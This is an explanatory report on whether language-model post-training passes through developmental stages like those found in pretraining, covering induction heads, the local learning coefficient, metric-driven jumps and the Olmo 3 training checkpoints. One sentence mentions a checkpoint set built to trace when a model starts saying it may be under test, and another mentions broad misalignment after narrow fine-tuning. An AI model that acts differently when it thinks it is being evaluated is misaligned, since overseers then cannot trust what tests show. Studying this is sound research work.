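# Whether post-training passes through developmental stages like those seen in pretraining

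## Post-training, checkpoints and what counts as a stage

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers; current open models have billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model in two parts. In pretraining, which comes first and takes longer, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Post-training covers everything developers do to the model afterwards, and it teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions.

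During pretraining, some of a model's internal mechanisms form in distinct periods, which researchers found by comparing copies of the model saved along the way. It is much less clear whether post-training has such periods. The answer matters to evaluators because they can look for the moment a model picks up a bad habit only if the habit appears at an identifiable point, rather than building up evenly over the run.

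### Weights, loss, updates and checkpoints

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual loss for next-token prediction, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over positions and texts. The loss is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 for a token given probability 0.01.

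In each update, the training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, finds which direction to move each weight to lower that loss, and moves each weight a small distance that way. The learning rate sets the distance. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during or at the end of a run. Each checkpoint is a complete, working model, so anyone with two of them can run the same test on both or compare their internals. A run's random seed fixes its chance elements, such as the order of the data. Comparing runs that differ only in seed shows which results depend on chance.

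### The scheduled sequence

The Olmo 3 models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are a good example because Ai2 has published nearly everything about them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training sequence. Pretraining minimizes the next-token loss on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining minimizes the same loss on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. A short extension on longer documents, again with the same loss, produces the base model.

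Post-training then changes the data and, after its first part, the loss as well.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimizes the next-token loss on example responses to prompts. Its most common form is instruction tuning, where the examples are instructions paired with good answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and minimizes −log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)). Δ₊ is the log-probability the model gives the preferred response minus the log-probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before the run, and Δ₋ is the same difference for the rejected response. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the loss holds the model to the frozen copy. The loss depends only on the gap between Δ₊ and Δ₋, so it can fall while both responses become less probable.

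Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model to maximize the average reward of its own answers. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and assigns the reward. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt, raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

Any of these methods can change all the weights or, in the variant called LoRA, only a small low-rank addition to the weight matrices. Each part normally starts from the weights the last one left. For example, Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think DPO* lists the SFT model as the starting point. The order isn't fixed. Ettinger and colleagues also trained RL-Zero, a series that goes straight from the base model to RL. They also put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, so even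 the "base" model has already seen the kind of text post-training uses.

Ettinger and colleagues call all these parts "stages", as most developers do. A developer chose where each one begins and ends, so this report calls them pipeline steps to distinguish them from developmental stages. It is unsurprising if a model behaves differently after DPO, because the developer changed the data and the loss. A developmental stage is a period within one run, bounded by marked changes in the rate or kind of learning that nobody scheduled.

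Hoogland and colleagues found stages in a training run that had no scheduled changes. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights on one kind of data with one loss. At many checkpoints they estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the current loss by less than a small amount ε shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ as ε shrinks, and λ is the LLC. A low value means that many directions of movement leave the loss unchanged. The estimated LLC rose and fell over training, and the brief plateaus between these changes divided the run into five periods.

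### Three things people call a phase transition

Researchers often call such periods, or the moments between them, phase transitions. The term comes from physics, where water turns to ice at a definite temperature, and it has at least three meanings in machine learning. It can mean an S-shaped curve, in which the loss stays flat, drops quickly and goes flat again. It can mean a jump in a measured behaviour, such as a test score that leaps from near zero to high. It can also mean a change in internal structure, where the network starts to compute its answers in a different way. These meanings blend easily. For example, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes "emergent abilities as phase transitions in training", although researchers first defined emergent abilities by comparing models of different sizes, without following any one model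 through its training.

Timaeus is a research group that studies how structure forms in neural networks. Its founders proposed that phase transitions organize learning, but conceded that nobody knew how common the transitions were. In October 2023, a commenter on *Announcing Timaeus* asked whether anyone had established that they exist outside toy models. The commenter granted that S-shaped loss curves are common, but objected that a phase transition in physics involves a change in which state minimizes an energy, and that nothing similar seemed to explain the best-known example, the formation of induction heads (components that continue a repeated pattern in the text). The commenter suggested instead that S-curves arise whenever several components have to grow together before any of them is useful.

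A small calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is ½(1 − ab)², which is lowest when their product is 1. Suppose also that both weights start equal and tiny. The gradient on a is proportional to b, and the gradient on b is proportional to a, so each grows slowly while the other is small. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the product p = ab follows dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), the equation of an S-curve. Starting from p = 0.0001, it takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. The drop in loss looks sudden on a plot, even though p follows the same smooth equation throughout.

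Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician who set out the agenda Timaeus follows, answered by distinguishing two kinds of phase transition. A Bayesian phase transition occurs in the posterior, the probability distribution over weight settings given n training examples. At a critical n, most of the probability shifts abruptly from one region of weights to another. This kind has a precise definition that matches physicists' usage. A dynamical phase transition occurs during a training run, when the weights linger under the influence of one critical point of the loss (a place where the slope is zero) and then come under the influence of another. Murfet wrote that he knew of no agreed formal definition of the dynamical kind, and that the link between the two is not obvious.

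*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a tiny network that squeezes six features into two dimensions, where the weights settle into regular polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a local learning coefficient (LLC) of 7, while the hexagon has a lower loss, 0.048, and a higher LLC, 8.5. Given n training examples, the posterior favours whichever shape has the smaller value of roughly n × loss + LLC × log n. When n is small, the logarithmic term matters most and the pentagon can be favoured, but when n is large the hexagon must be. In ordinary training runs, each drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC. Chen and colleagues offered this as support for the hypothesis that each transition during training reflects a Bayesian transition, meaning a change in which solution the posterior favours as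 n grows.

Murfet granted that Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy models were "not established yet", though he was reasonably confident of them. The commenter finally asked people who write "phase transition" to specify whether they mean an S-curve or something more precise. That seems right, because the loss log alone is enough to establish an S-curve, while a claim about mechanism needs more evidence. Hoogland and colleagues later provided some of that evidence from a model larger than the toy, but they too describe the Bayesian theory as an analogy that guides their method and leave its connection to ordinary training as an open problem.

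### How a metric can produce a jump

The scoring method can also create apparent jumps in behaviour. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens out of ten, on average | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
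| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Per-token accuracy rises steadily, and its second gain is half the size of its first. The exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When per-token accuracy is near 0.5, one more percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the exact-match score; near 0.95, it adds more than six. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. With 100 questions and a true score of 0.001, the measured score will be exactly zero about nine times in ten, so an ability that was improving all along seems to appear suddenly.

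In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about models of increasing size. They acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but the formula still reproduced the shape of the published jumps. The GPT-3 family's sudden gains on arithmetic problems became smooth when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. They compared models of different sizes, but the arithmetic depends only on p, so it applies equally to successive checkpoints of one model.

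The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that made the term popular, performance on three BIG-Bench tasks still jumped under metrics that give partial credit. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues count one such metric, a version of ROUGE, among the distorting ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives stronger evidence from intermediate checkpoints scored on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence can miss an obvious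 jump. For example, four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the cutoff.

### The test for a developmental stage

A change inside a post-training run counts here as a developmental stage if it meets five conditions.

1. An observer can date it to a span of updates within one run.
2. It shows in more than one independent measurement.
3. It goes with a change in the model's internal structure.
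4. It recurs when someone repeats the run with other seeds.
5. No change of data, learning rate or metric explains it.

This is deliberately stricter than most usage, because each condition guards against a mistake that came up in the disputes above. Hoogland and colleagues' small model mostly meets the conditions. Plateaus in the LLC date its periods, separate measurements of its predictions and attention heads change along with most of them, and other seeds give similar divisions. The LLC clearly marks off the fifth and last period, but the original study did not determine what develops during it, as *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes. That period fails the third condition until someone finds a structure that forms there. The dates also depend on some judgement, because Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve, take its slope against the logarithm of training time, and treat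 a slope below a small threshold as flat.

The fourth condition can also exclude real changes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to do addition under many seeds and scored each by its worst single token, a continuous measure. The models still fell into clusters, some with the ability and some without. The split was therefore not an artefact of scoring, but a change that only some seeds undergo isn't a regular stage of training. Agreement between seeds is also weaker evidence in post-training than in pretraining, because every post-training run begins from the same pretrained weights and a new seed changes little more than the order of the data and the random draws.

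The events most likely to disqualify a change under the fifth condition are the move from one pipeline step to the next, a planned cut in the learning rate, and the start of a second pass through the same examples, when the loss can drop simply because the model has seen them before. The condition has to be read differently for RL, where the model generates its own training data and the data shift whenever the model does. In that case, only a data shift that the developer scheduled can disqualify a change.

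### The checkpoints that make the question answerable

Most companies release only finished models, which rules out this kind of study. A few open model families include earlier checkpoints, among them OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, which Ai2 released before Olmo 3. Ai2 published intermediate checkpoints of the OLMo 2 base models. For Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, it published the model after SFT and after DPO, as well as the finished version. Checkpoints taken at the end of a pipeline step show its overall effect, but researchers need checkpoints from partway through the step to see stages within it.

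Ai2 has published post-training checkpoints for Olmo 3. Its *Olmo 3 7B Think* page lists them alongside the final model, named by update number (step_1375, for example), and its *Olmo 3 post training* collection includes intermediate checkpoints for each subject area of the RL-Zero models. Ettinger and colleagues name two other projects that are open in the same way, Marin and Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus* announcement lists intermediate checkpoints among the published materials for Apertus, a Swiss model from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. According to Hack Apertus, a series of hackathons built on the model, the first version was released in September 2025 and version 1.5, which continues the original's pretraining, in July 2026.

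Outsiders have begun to fill the gaps by rerunning Ai2's recipes. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* holds 20 checkpoints from one such rerun, which its makers checked against the official model with automated judges. They spaced the checkpoints more closely early in the run, where they say the changes are most dramatic. But the earliest is at update 500, so everything that happened before then appears as one change from the base model. For the larger model, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* covers this early period with checkpoints every 25 updates up to update 100. Its makers wanted to trace when the model starts saying in its answers that someone may be testing it.

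## The stages found in pretraining

The best-documented developmental stage in pretraining is the formation of induction heads, which are a type of attention head. Language models are usually transformers, which keep a vector of numbers for every token and pass these vectors through a stack of layers that each add something to them. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for every position so far, and copies information from the positions whose keys match best.

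### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Continuing a repeated pattern takes two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has just begun to appear a second time.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position's vector a record of the token just before it. The vector at the first "urs" now records that "D" came before.
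2. In the later layer, the induction head's query at the new "D" matches keys that record a preceding "D". The best match is the first "urs".
3. The induction head copies "urs" from that position and raises its probability as the next token.

The rule works for any tokens, including random ones, so it isn't a memorized table of common phrases. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on a repeated random sequence, where they attend to the token that followed the current token last time and make that token more likely.

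"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. It rose from under 0.15 nats (units of natural-log loss) to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training, whatever the model's size. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss also briefly fell faster, which left a small bump in a curve that otherwise flattened steadily. One-layer models showed none of these changes, and they can't form induction heads, which require attention heads in two different layers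 to work together.

Predictions on individual tokens changed as expected from a copying rule. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which had appeared before. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always been followed by "Dursley" until then.

Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay that could explain the window. When they let each key combine information from the current token and the one before it, which replaces the previous-token head's separate step, one-layer models developed in-context learning and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints for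 the large ones. They also acknowledged that the window might be when a model first learns to combine layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in a small, controlled task, where a model had to label an item using labelled examples in the context. The model first learned to choose at random between the two labels in the context, ignoring the other three. Then the loss dropped suddenly to near zero, accuracy reached 99.99%, and induction heads formed. In the finished model, cutting the first-layer heads' direct route to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Those heads had helped lower the loss at earlier checkpoints, so the model had switched mechanisms.

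### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Olsson and colleagues knew what kind of head to look for. Hoogland and colleagues wanted a method that finds stages without knowing in advance what will form, and they chose the LLC, the measure of how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Its estimator is

λ̂ = nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)).

Here w* is the checkpoint's weights, Lₙ is the average loss on n examples, and β is 1/log n. E is an average over weight settings w near the checkpoint, drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). This favours settings with a low loss, and the constant γ keeps them close to w*. In practice, a program starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps, each combining the gradient of the loss, a pull back towards w* and random noise. It averages the loss along the way, subtracts the checkpoint's loss and multiplies by nβ.

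An example with one weight shows why this measures constraint. Suppose the loss near the minimum is aw², and ignore the pull back. The sampled values of w follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβa), so the average excess loss is a times that, or 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½, whatever the value of a. A loss of w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, gives ¼, and a weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The LLC therefore depends on the power of w with which the loss rises from the minimum, not on the coefficient that sets how steep the valley is.

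This distinguishes the LLC from the usual curvature measures, which come from the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In one of their models, Hoogland and colleagues found that two such measures detected only one of the four boundaries that the LLC marked. The theory behind the LLC assumes that w* is at a minimum of the loss, but a half-trained model is not at one. The estimates were still stable throughout training when the pull back toward w* was strong enough, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the reason as an open problem.

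### Ten periods in two small models

The first model was the small two-layer, attention-only language model described earlier. It was trained on about 5 billion tokens in 50,000 updates at a constant learning rate. The second was a transformer with about 52,000 parameters that learned to do linear regression from examples. Each input was a list of up to eight pairs (x, y), where x was four random numbers and y was a weighted sum of them plus noise. The hidden weights in this sum stayed the same within a list and changed between lists, so the model could predict a new y well only by inferring them from the earlier pairs.

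Like the language model's run, the regression run fell into five periods. Its figures come from one of five seeds.

| Model and period | Updates | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the last token alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short sequences; use of token position |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
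| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing identified |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Ignoring the examples and predicting the average, zero |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context regression; fixed attention patterns |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights in the output layers shrink to zero |
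| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Little change |

The language model built its induction circuit in the order that the mechanism requires, with previous-token heads first and induction heads second. Near the start of the second period, thousands of updates before their attention patterns changed, the future induction heads had already begun to read from the part of the vectors that the future previous-token heads write to. This fits the explanation of S-curves in which two components each grow slowly while the other is small.

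In the third and fourth periods of the regression run, the loss fell by only 0.12 over 280,000 updates, and a reader of the loss curve would probably have called the run finished. Meanwhile, the LLC fell by 56, and many of the weights that rescale the vectors between layers went to zero. Once a rescaling weight is zero, the weights that multiply its output no longer affect the answer, so the loss constrains fewer directions in weight space. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Hoogland and colleagues think the shrinking weights explain at least part of the fall in the LLC, but they don't claim to have shown this.

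The LLC also marks boundaries that have no known interpretation. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer language model that, like the two-layer model, learned to predict from the last token by update 900. But its LLC had an extra boundary at around update 400 and then fell, and they did not investigate why.

An early version of their paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, checked the stage boundaries with a second method, essential dynamics, which analyzes the model's outputs instead of its weights. The later version leaves this out. Hoogland and colleagues ran every checkpoint on the same inputs and recorded each checkpoint's outputs as one long vector. They then used principal component analysis to find the three directions in which these vectors varied most, and plotted the run as a curve along them. They looked for moments when the curve turned sharply or briefly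 circled a fixed point. Even a random walk produces smooth, curving plots under this analysis, so they counted a moment only if it showed up in every pair of dimensions.

The language model had two such moments, at updates 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of the second and fourth periods. The match was weaker in the regression model, which had four, at updates 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. Its LLC boundaries were at 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. The first three moments are close enough to these boundaries to be loose support, but the last falls in the middle of a period.

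### What larger open models show

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for sudden changes in three open models with about a billion weights each, to choose checkpoints for comparing internal features. They tested subject–verb agreement with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb is right, so guessing scores 50%. They also measured how similar the middle layer's activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads a text) were between checkpoints.

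Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and its activations changed markedly over the same span. A smaller bend in the curve at 1 billion tokens suggests that it learned some kinds of agreement, such as irregular plurals, before harder ones where another clause comes between subject and verb. After 4 billion tokens, accuracy held steady until training ended at 286 billion.

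OLMo-1B's changes were more staggered, with a gain at 2 billion tokens, an adjustment at 4 billion and a consolidation near 33 billion. Accuracy mostly levelled off after that, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, accuracy jumped within the first 6 billion tokens, and the size of the jump varied by language.

These changes are less sudden than they appear. Pythia-1B's rise happened over a 31-fold increase in training data, but it looks like a jump because researchers plot tokens on a logarithmic scale. The test also counts a pair as correct as soon as the right verb becomes slightly more probable than the wrong one, which may account for some of the jump.

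*Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) compares models of about 7 billion weights with human brains. Six people watched 8.3 hours of films and television in a brain scanner. For each of 18 to 28 checkpoints per model, the researchers fed the model written descriptions of the scenes and fitted a linear map from its activations to the recorded brain activity. They scored the map on scenes not used to fit it. They also tested each checkpoint on multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how well the correct answers predicted its activations.

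They reported three "phase transitions", meaning periods in which these measures move together in a new way. Between about 1 and 10 billion tokens, the brain match and the benchmark scores both rose sharply. From 10 to about 300 billion tokens, the benchmark scores stalled and the brain match declined. After that, the benchmark scores rose sharply again and the brain match recovered slightly. The pattern appeared in OLMo-2, OLMo-0724 and LLM-jp, a Japanese–English model, but only in languages each model had learned well. Activations resembled each other within a period and differed between periods.

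"Transition" is a strange term for the third one, which covers more than nine-tenths of OLMo-2's 3.9 trillion tokens. Nakagi and colleagues also focused on the later layers, partly because those changed most between checkpoints. That choice makes divisions easier to find, though they report similar results in neighbouring layers.

### Which stages pass the test

Induction-head formation meets all five conditions in small models. It happens at an identifiable point in training, it shows in the loss, behaviour and attention patterns, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) identifies it as a distinct stage in all five of Hoogland and colleagues' seeds. The learning rate was constant, so a change in its schedule could not have caused the transition. In Olsson and colleagues' larger models, the evidence that the heads cause the improvement in in-context learning is weaker, but the heads and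 the improvement appeared together across many model sizes and in more than one dataset, which is a harder test than changing the seed.

The language model's second period also meets the conditions, because the model began to depend on token position just as its predictions of short sequences improved. The first period of each small model qualifies less clearly. Hoogland and colleagues identified what the model learned to predict in these periods but did not identify any internal structure that formed, so the periods fall short on the third condition.

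The shrinking weights in the regression model meet the first four conditions. The fifth is harder to judge, because that model's learning rate rose steadily until update 250,000, halfway through the run, and then fell. No stage boundary coincides with that peak, so the learning rate schedule probably didn't create the boundaries, though it may have moved them.

The language model's last period, which no known structure explains, also varies between runs. In three of the five seeds, the LLC split that period in two, and Hoogland and colleagues considered the late estimates too noisy to interpret. The evidence for the regression model's last period comes mainly from the LLC.

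Pythia-1B's gain in agreement occurs at a known point in training and is supported by two measurements, but it comes from one run and a score with a threshold. The shift in activations shows that something inside the model changed, but not what. Nakagi and colleagues' first period has better support, since three models trained on different data went through it at similar points. Their other two periods look more like broad descriptions of how training went than stages with a known mechanism.

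Induction heads are the only structure from the small models that has so far been checked in large ones, so findings about them carry over best. The LLC curves come from models with at most 3.4 million weights, and the language model has only attention layers. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their 5,000-token vocabulary made the first period stand out, because a larger vocabulary makes each pair of tokens rarer. They conjecture that the broad course of training stays simple at larger scale, but their data can't test that.

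The timing of the stages, including how far through a run they occur, carries over worst from one model to another. The small language model finished forming its induction heads about a third of the way through its run. Olsson and colleagues put the window at perhaps the first 1 or 2% of training for their large models. If the window still closes at around 5 billion tokens, a model pretrained on 5.9 trillion, like the largest Olmo 3, has its induction heads within the first 0.1% of pretraining, long before post-training begins.

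## How long post-training lasts and where it starts from

Developmental stages are harder to find in post-training than in pretraining. Post-training is so much shorter that a stage could begin and end within a few dozen updates, and it starts from a model that already has whatever formed during pretraining. Olmo 3 7B, the version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, illustrates the scale of this difficulty.

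### One model's training in numbers

Ettinger and colleagues post-trained Olmo 3 7B in several ways, producing models that include Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. The table covers the Think model and one RL-Zero run, which skips SFT and DPO. Figures marked "about" are the total data divided by the data per update. The SFT figure holds only if the 45.4 billion tokens include both passes through the examples.

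| Pipeline step | Updates | Data per update | Total data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,413,814 | 4.2 million tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Midtraining | about 47,700 | 2.1 million tokens | 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 |
| Long-context extension | 11,921 | 4.2 million tokens | 50 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 |
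| SFT (Think) | about 44,000 | 1 million tokens | 45.4 billion tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO (Think) | about 1,170 | 128 pairs | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸, falling |
| RL (Think) | 1,400 | 8 answers to each of 64 prompts | 104,869 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RL-Zero | 2,000 | 8 answers to each of 32 prompts | 13,314 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the Think model's SFT data has about 2.3 million examples. Other Olmo 3 models used more preference pairs for DPO, with 200,000 for the larger 32B Think model and 260,000 for the 7B Instruct model.

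SFT, DPO and RL together take about 47,000 updates, nearly all of them in SFT. That is 3% of the 1.47 million updates used to train the base model. The Think model's RL run ends before using every prompt once, but the RL-Zero run goes through its 13,314 prompts almost five times, so a sudden gain late in the RL-Zero run could come from repeated prompts.

### What one update amounts to

Updates in different pipeline steps aren't directly comparable, partly because they use different amounts of feedback. A pretraining update compares the model's predictions with about 4 million correct tokens. An update in the Think model's RL run uses 512 answers of up to 32,768 tokens each, and each answer gets only one reward.

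The main part of pretraining took about 45 days for the 32B model, or six seconds per update. Its first RL run took about five days. If the 750 updates that Ettinger and colleagues list for the 32B model belong to that run, each took roughly ten minutes.

The learning rate makes the biggest difference. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, which rescales each weight's gradient so that one update moves the weight by roughly the learning rate or less, however large the gradient is. The sum of the learning rates over a run is therefore a rough ceiling on how far any one weight can move. For Olmo 3 7B, this sum is about 210 in pretraining, 2.2 in the Think model's SFT, 0.0014 in its RL and 0.00005 in its DPO. By this measure, the whole DPO run can move a weight about as far as one SFT update can.

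Small weight movement is also often used to argue that fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime. But how far the weights move is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changes, because billions of weights can each move slightly in directions that add up. The 7B Think model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 67.8 after SFT to 72.7 after that same DPO run.

The learning rate also jumps between pipeline steps. It falls to 3 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of pretraining, and midtraining then starts at seven times that value with no warm-up. In DPO, the learning rate rises from zero over the first tenth of the run, or about 117 updates. If a model's behaviour changes during those updates, researchers need to repeat the run with a different warm-up before they can call the change a developmental stage.

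### Changes that fall between checkpoints

Researchers usually plot pretraining on a logarithmic time axis, which gives each doubling of training time the same width. This suits pretraining because many changes come early, but it requires checkpoints from early in training. The Pythia models have checkpoints at updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then at regular intervals.

Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used these checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* to see when models learn English word forms. They measured, for example, whether a model gives "I love books." a higher probability than "I love book." In Pythia, the preference for correct forms began to grow by about 100 million tokens, or around update 48. They couldn't date the same change in Olmo 3 because Ai2 released no checkpoints from that early in training. The first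 one they used after the random starting weights is from update 1,000, when the model had already read 4.2 billion tokens. Only one of these checkpoints falls in the window when Olmo 3's induction heads probably formed.

Post-training takes up even less space on a logarithmic axis that continues from pretraining. A 1,400-update RL run would occupy less than a thousandth of the width of a tenfold increase, so researchers have to restart the update count at the beginning of each pipeline step. The first 40 updates of that run then fill half the axis, and the broad misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning may set in within that span.

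Checkpoints from the end of each pipeline step show none of this, and even regular checkpoints can miss it. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B Instruct at six checkpoints, 60 updates apart, and its average preference for correct forms stayed flat. But the Instruct model fails one verb test that its base model passes. Either that change came before update 60, possibly in an earlier pipeline step, or it was too small to show in the average.

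One checkpoint from before a change and one from after it are enough to show that it happened, but telling whether it was sudden requires several from during the change. A 1,400-update run needs only 13 checkpoints to cover its start, its end and every power-of-two update in between.

Some starting points are averages of the weights from two training runs. For the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice with the data in different orders and averaged the two sets of final weights. They also averaged two SFT models trained at different learning rates. Nobody can follow the model's development through the averaging, because no sequence of updates produced the averaged weights. The order of models can also be confusing, since the 7B Instruct model begins its SFT from the Think model's SFT weights, as Karouzos and colleagues note.

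### When a model becomes tunable

Researchers can learn how much the starting point matters by fine-tuning checkpoints from different points in a model's pretraining. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) took evenly spaced checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an older Ai2 model, and fine-tuned each one separately on four tasks: writing summaries, writing questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting paraphrases. Each task had 6,000 training examples. They also tested the checkpoints before fine-tuning, with four solved examples in the prompt.

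Before fine-tuning, the model's scores on some test datasets rose early in pretraining and stopped improving after update 342,000. Its scores on others, including a yes-or-no question set and a set of news summaries, stayed flat throughout pretraining. Fine-tuning helped most on tasks that the model hadn't learned from pretraining. Sun and Dredze also found that more pretraining improved the model in ways that appeared only after fine-tuning, so a model may still be learning something useful while its scores are flat.

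After fine-tuning, early pretraining checkpoints did well only when the test prompts had the same format as the training prompts. Later checkpoints did about equally well with that format or an ordinary written instruction. Sun and Dredze infer that fine-tuning teaches the format of an answer, while longer pretraining builds the ability to follow instructions.

Models fine-tuned on classification lost an average of 61.4% of their score on tasks that required writing, whichever point in pretraining they started from. Models fine-tuned on writing tasks kept their classification scores, but the base models were guessing at random on classification, so they had little to lose.

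OLMo-1B seems to have become tunable gradually, with variation by task, and these results don't identify a moment when it happened. However, the checkpoints are evenly spaced, so few of them fall early in pretraining, when the model changes fastest.

The learning rate also complicates these experiments. It is still high midway through pretraining, so the weights keep changing a lot and settle only as it falls. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) warn in *EvoLM* that intermediate checkpoints may therefore do worse after fine-tuning than models trained to the same token count with a complete learning-rate schedule. To avoid this, they trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion weights, each on its own full schedule. Their standard recipe was pretraining on general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, followed by SFT on 100,000 solved problems and RL on 100,000 more.

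Longer pretraining helped less and less. After SFT, the 1B model's accuracy on mathematics (taking the most common of 16 answers) was 8% with 20 billion tokens of pretraining, 15% with 80 billion and 17% with 320 billion. RL raised the scores, but they levelled off after the same amount of pretraining. Some scores on tasks outside mathematics fell after 160 billion tokens.

The 4B model looks more like a case of sudden readiness. With 80 billion tokens of pretraining, its single-answer accuracy after SFT was 11.3%, slightly below the 1B model's 12.1%. With 160 billion, it was 22.0%, compared with the 1B model's 12.8%. Qi and colleagues describe this as the larger model unlocking its scale. But this compares two amounts of pretraining and uses an all-or-nothing score.

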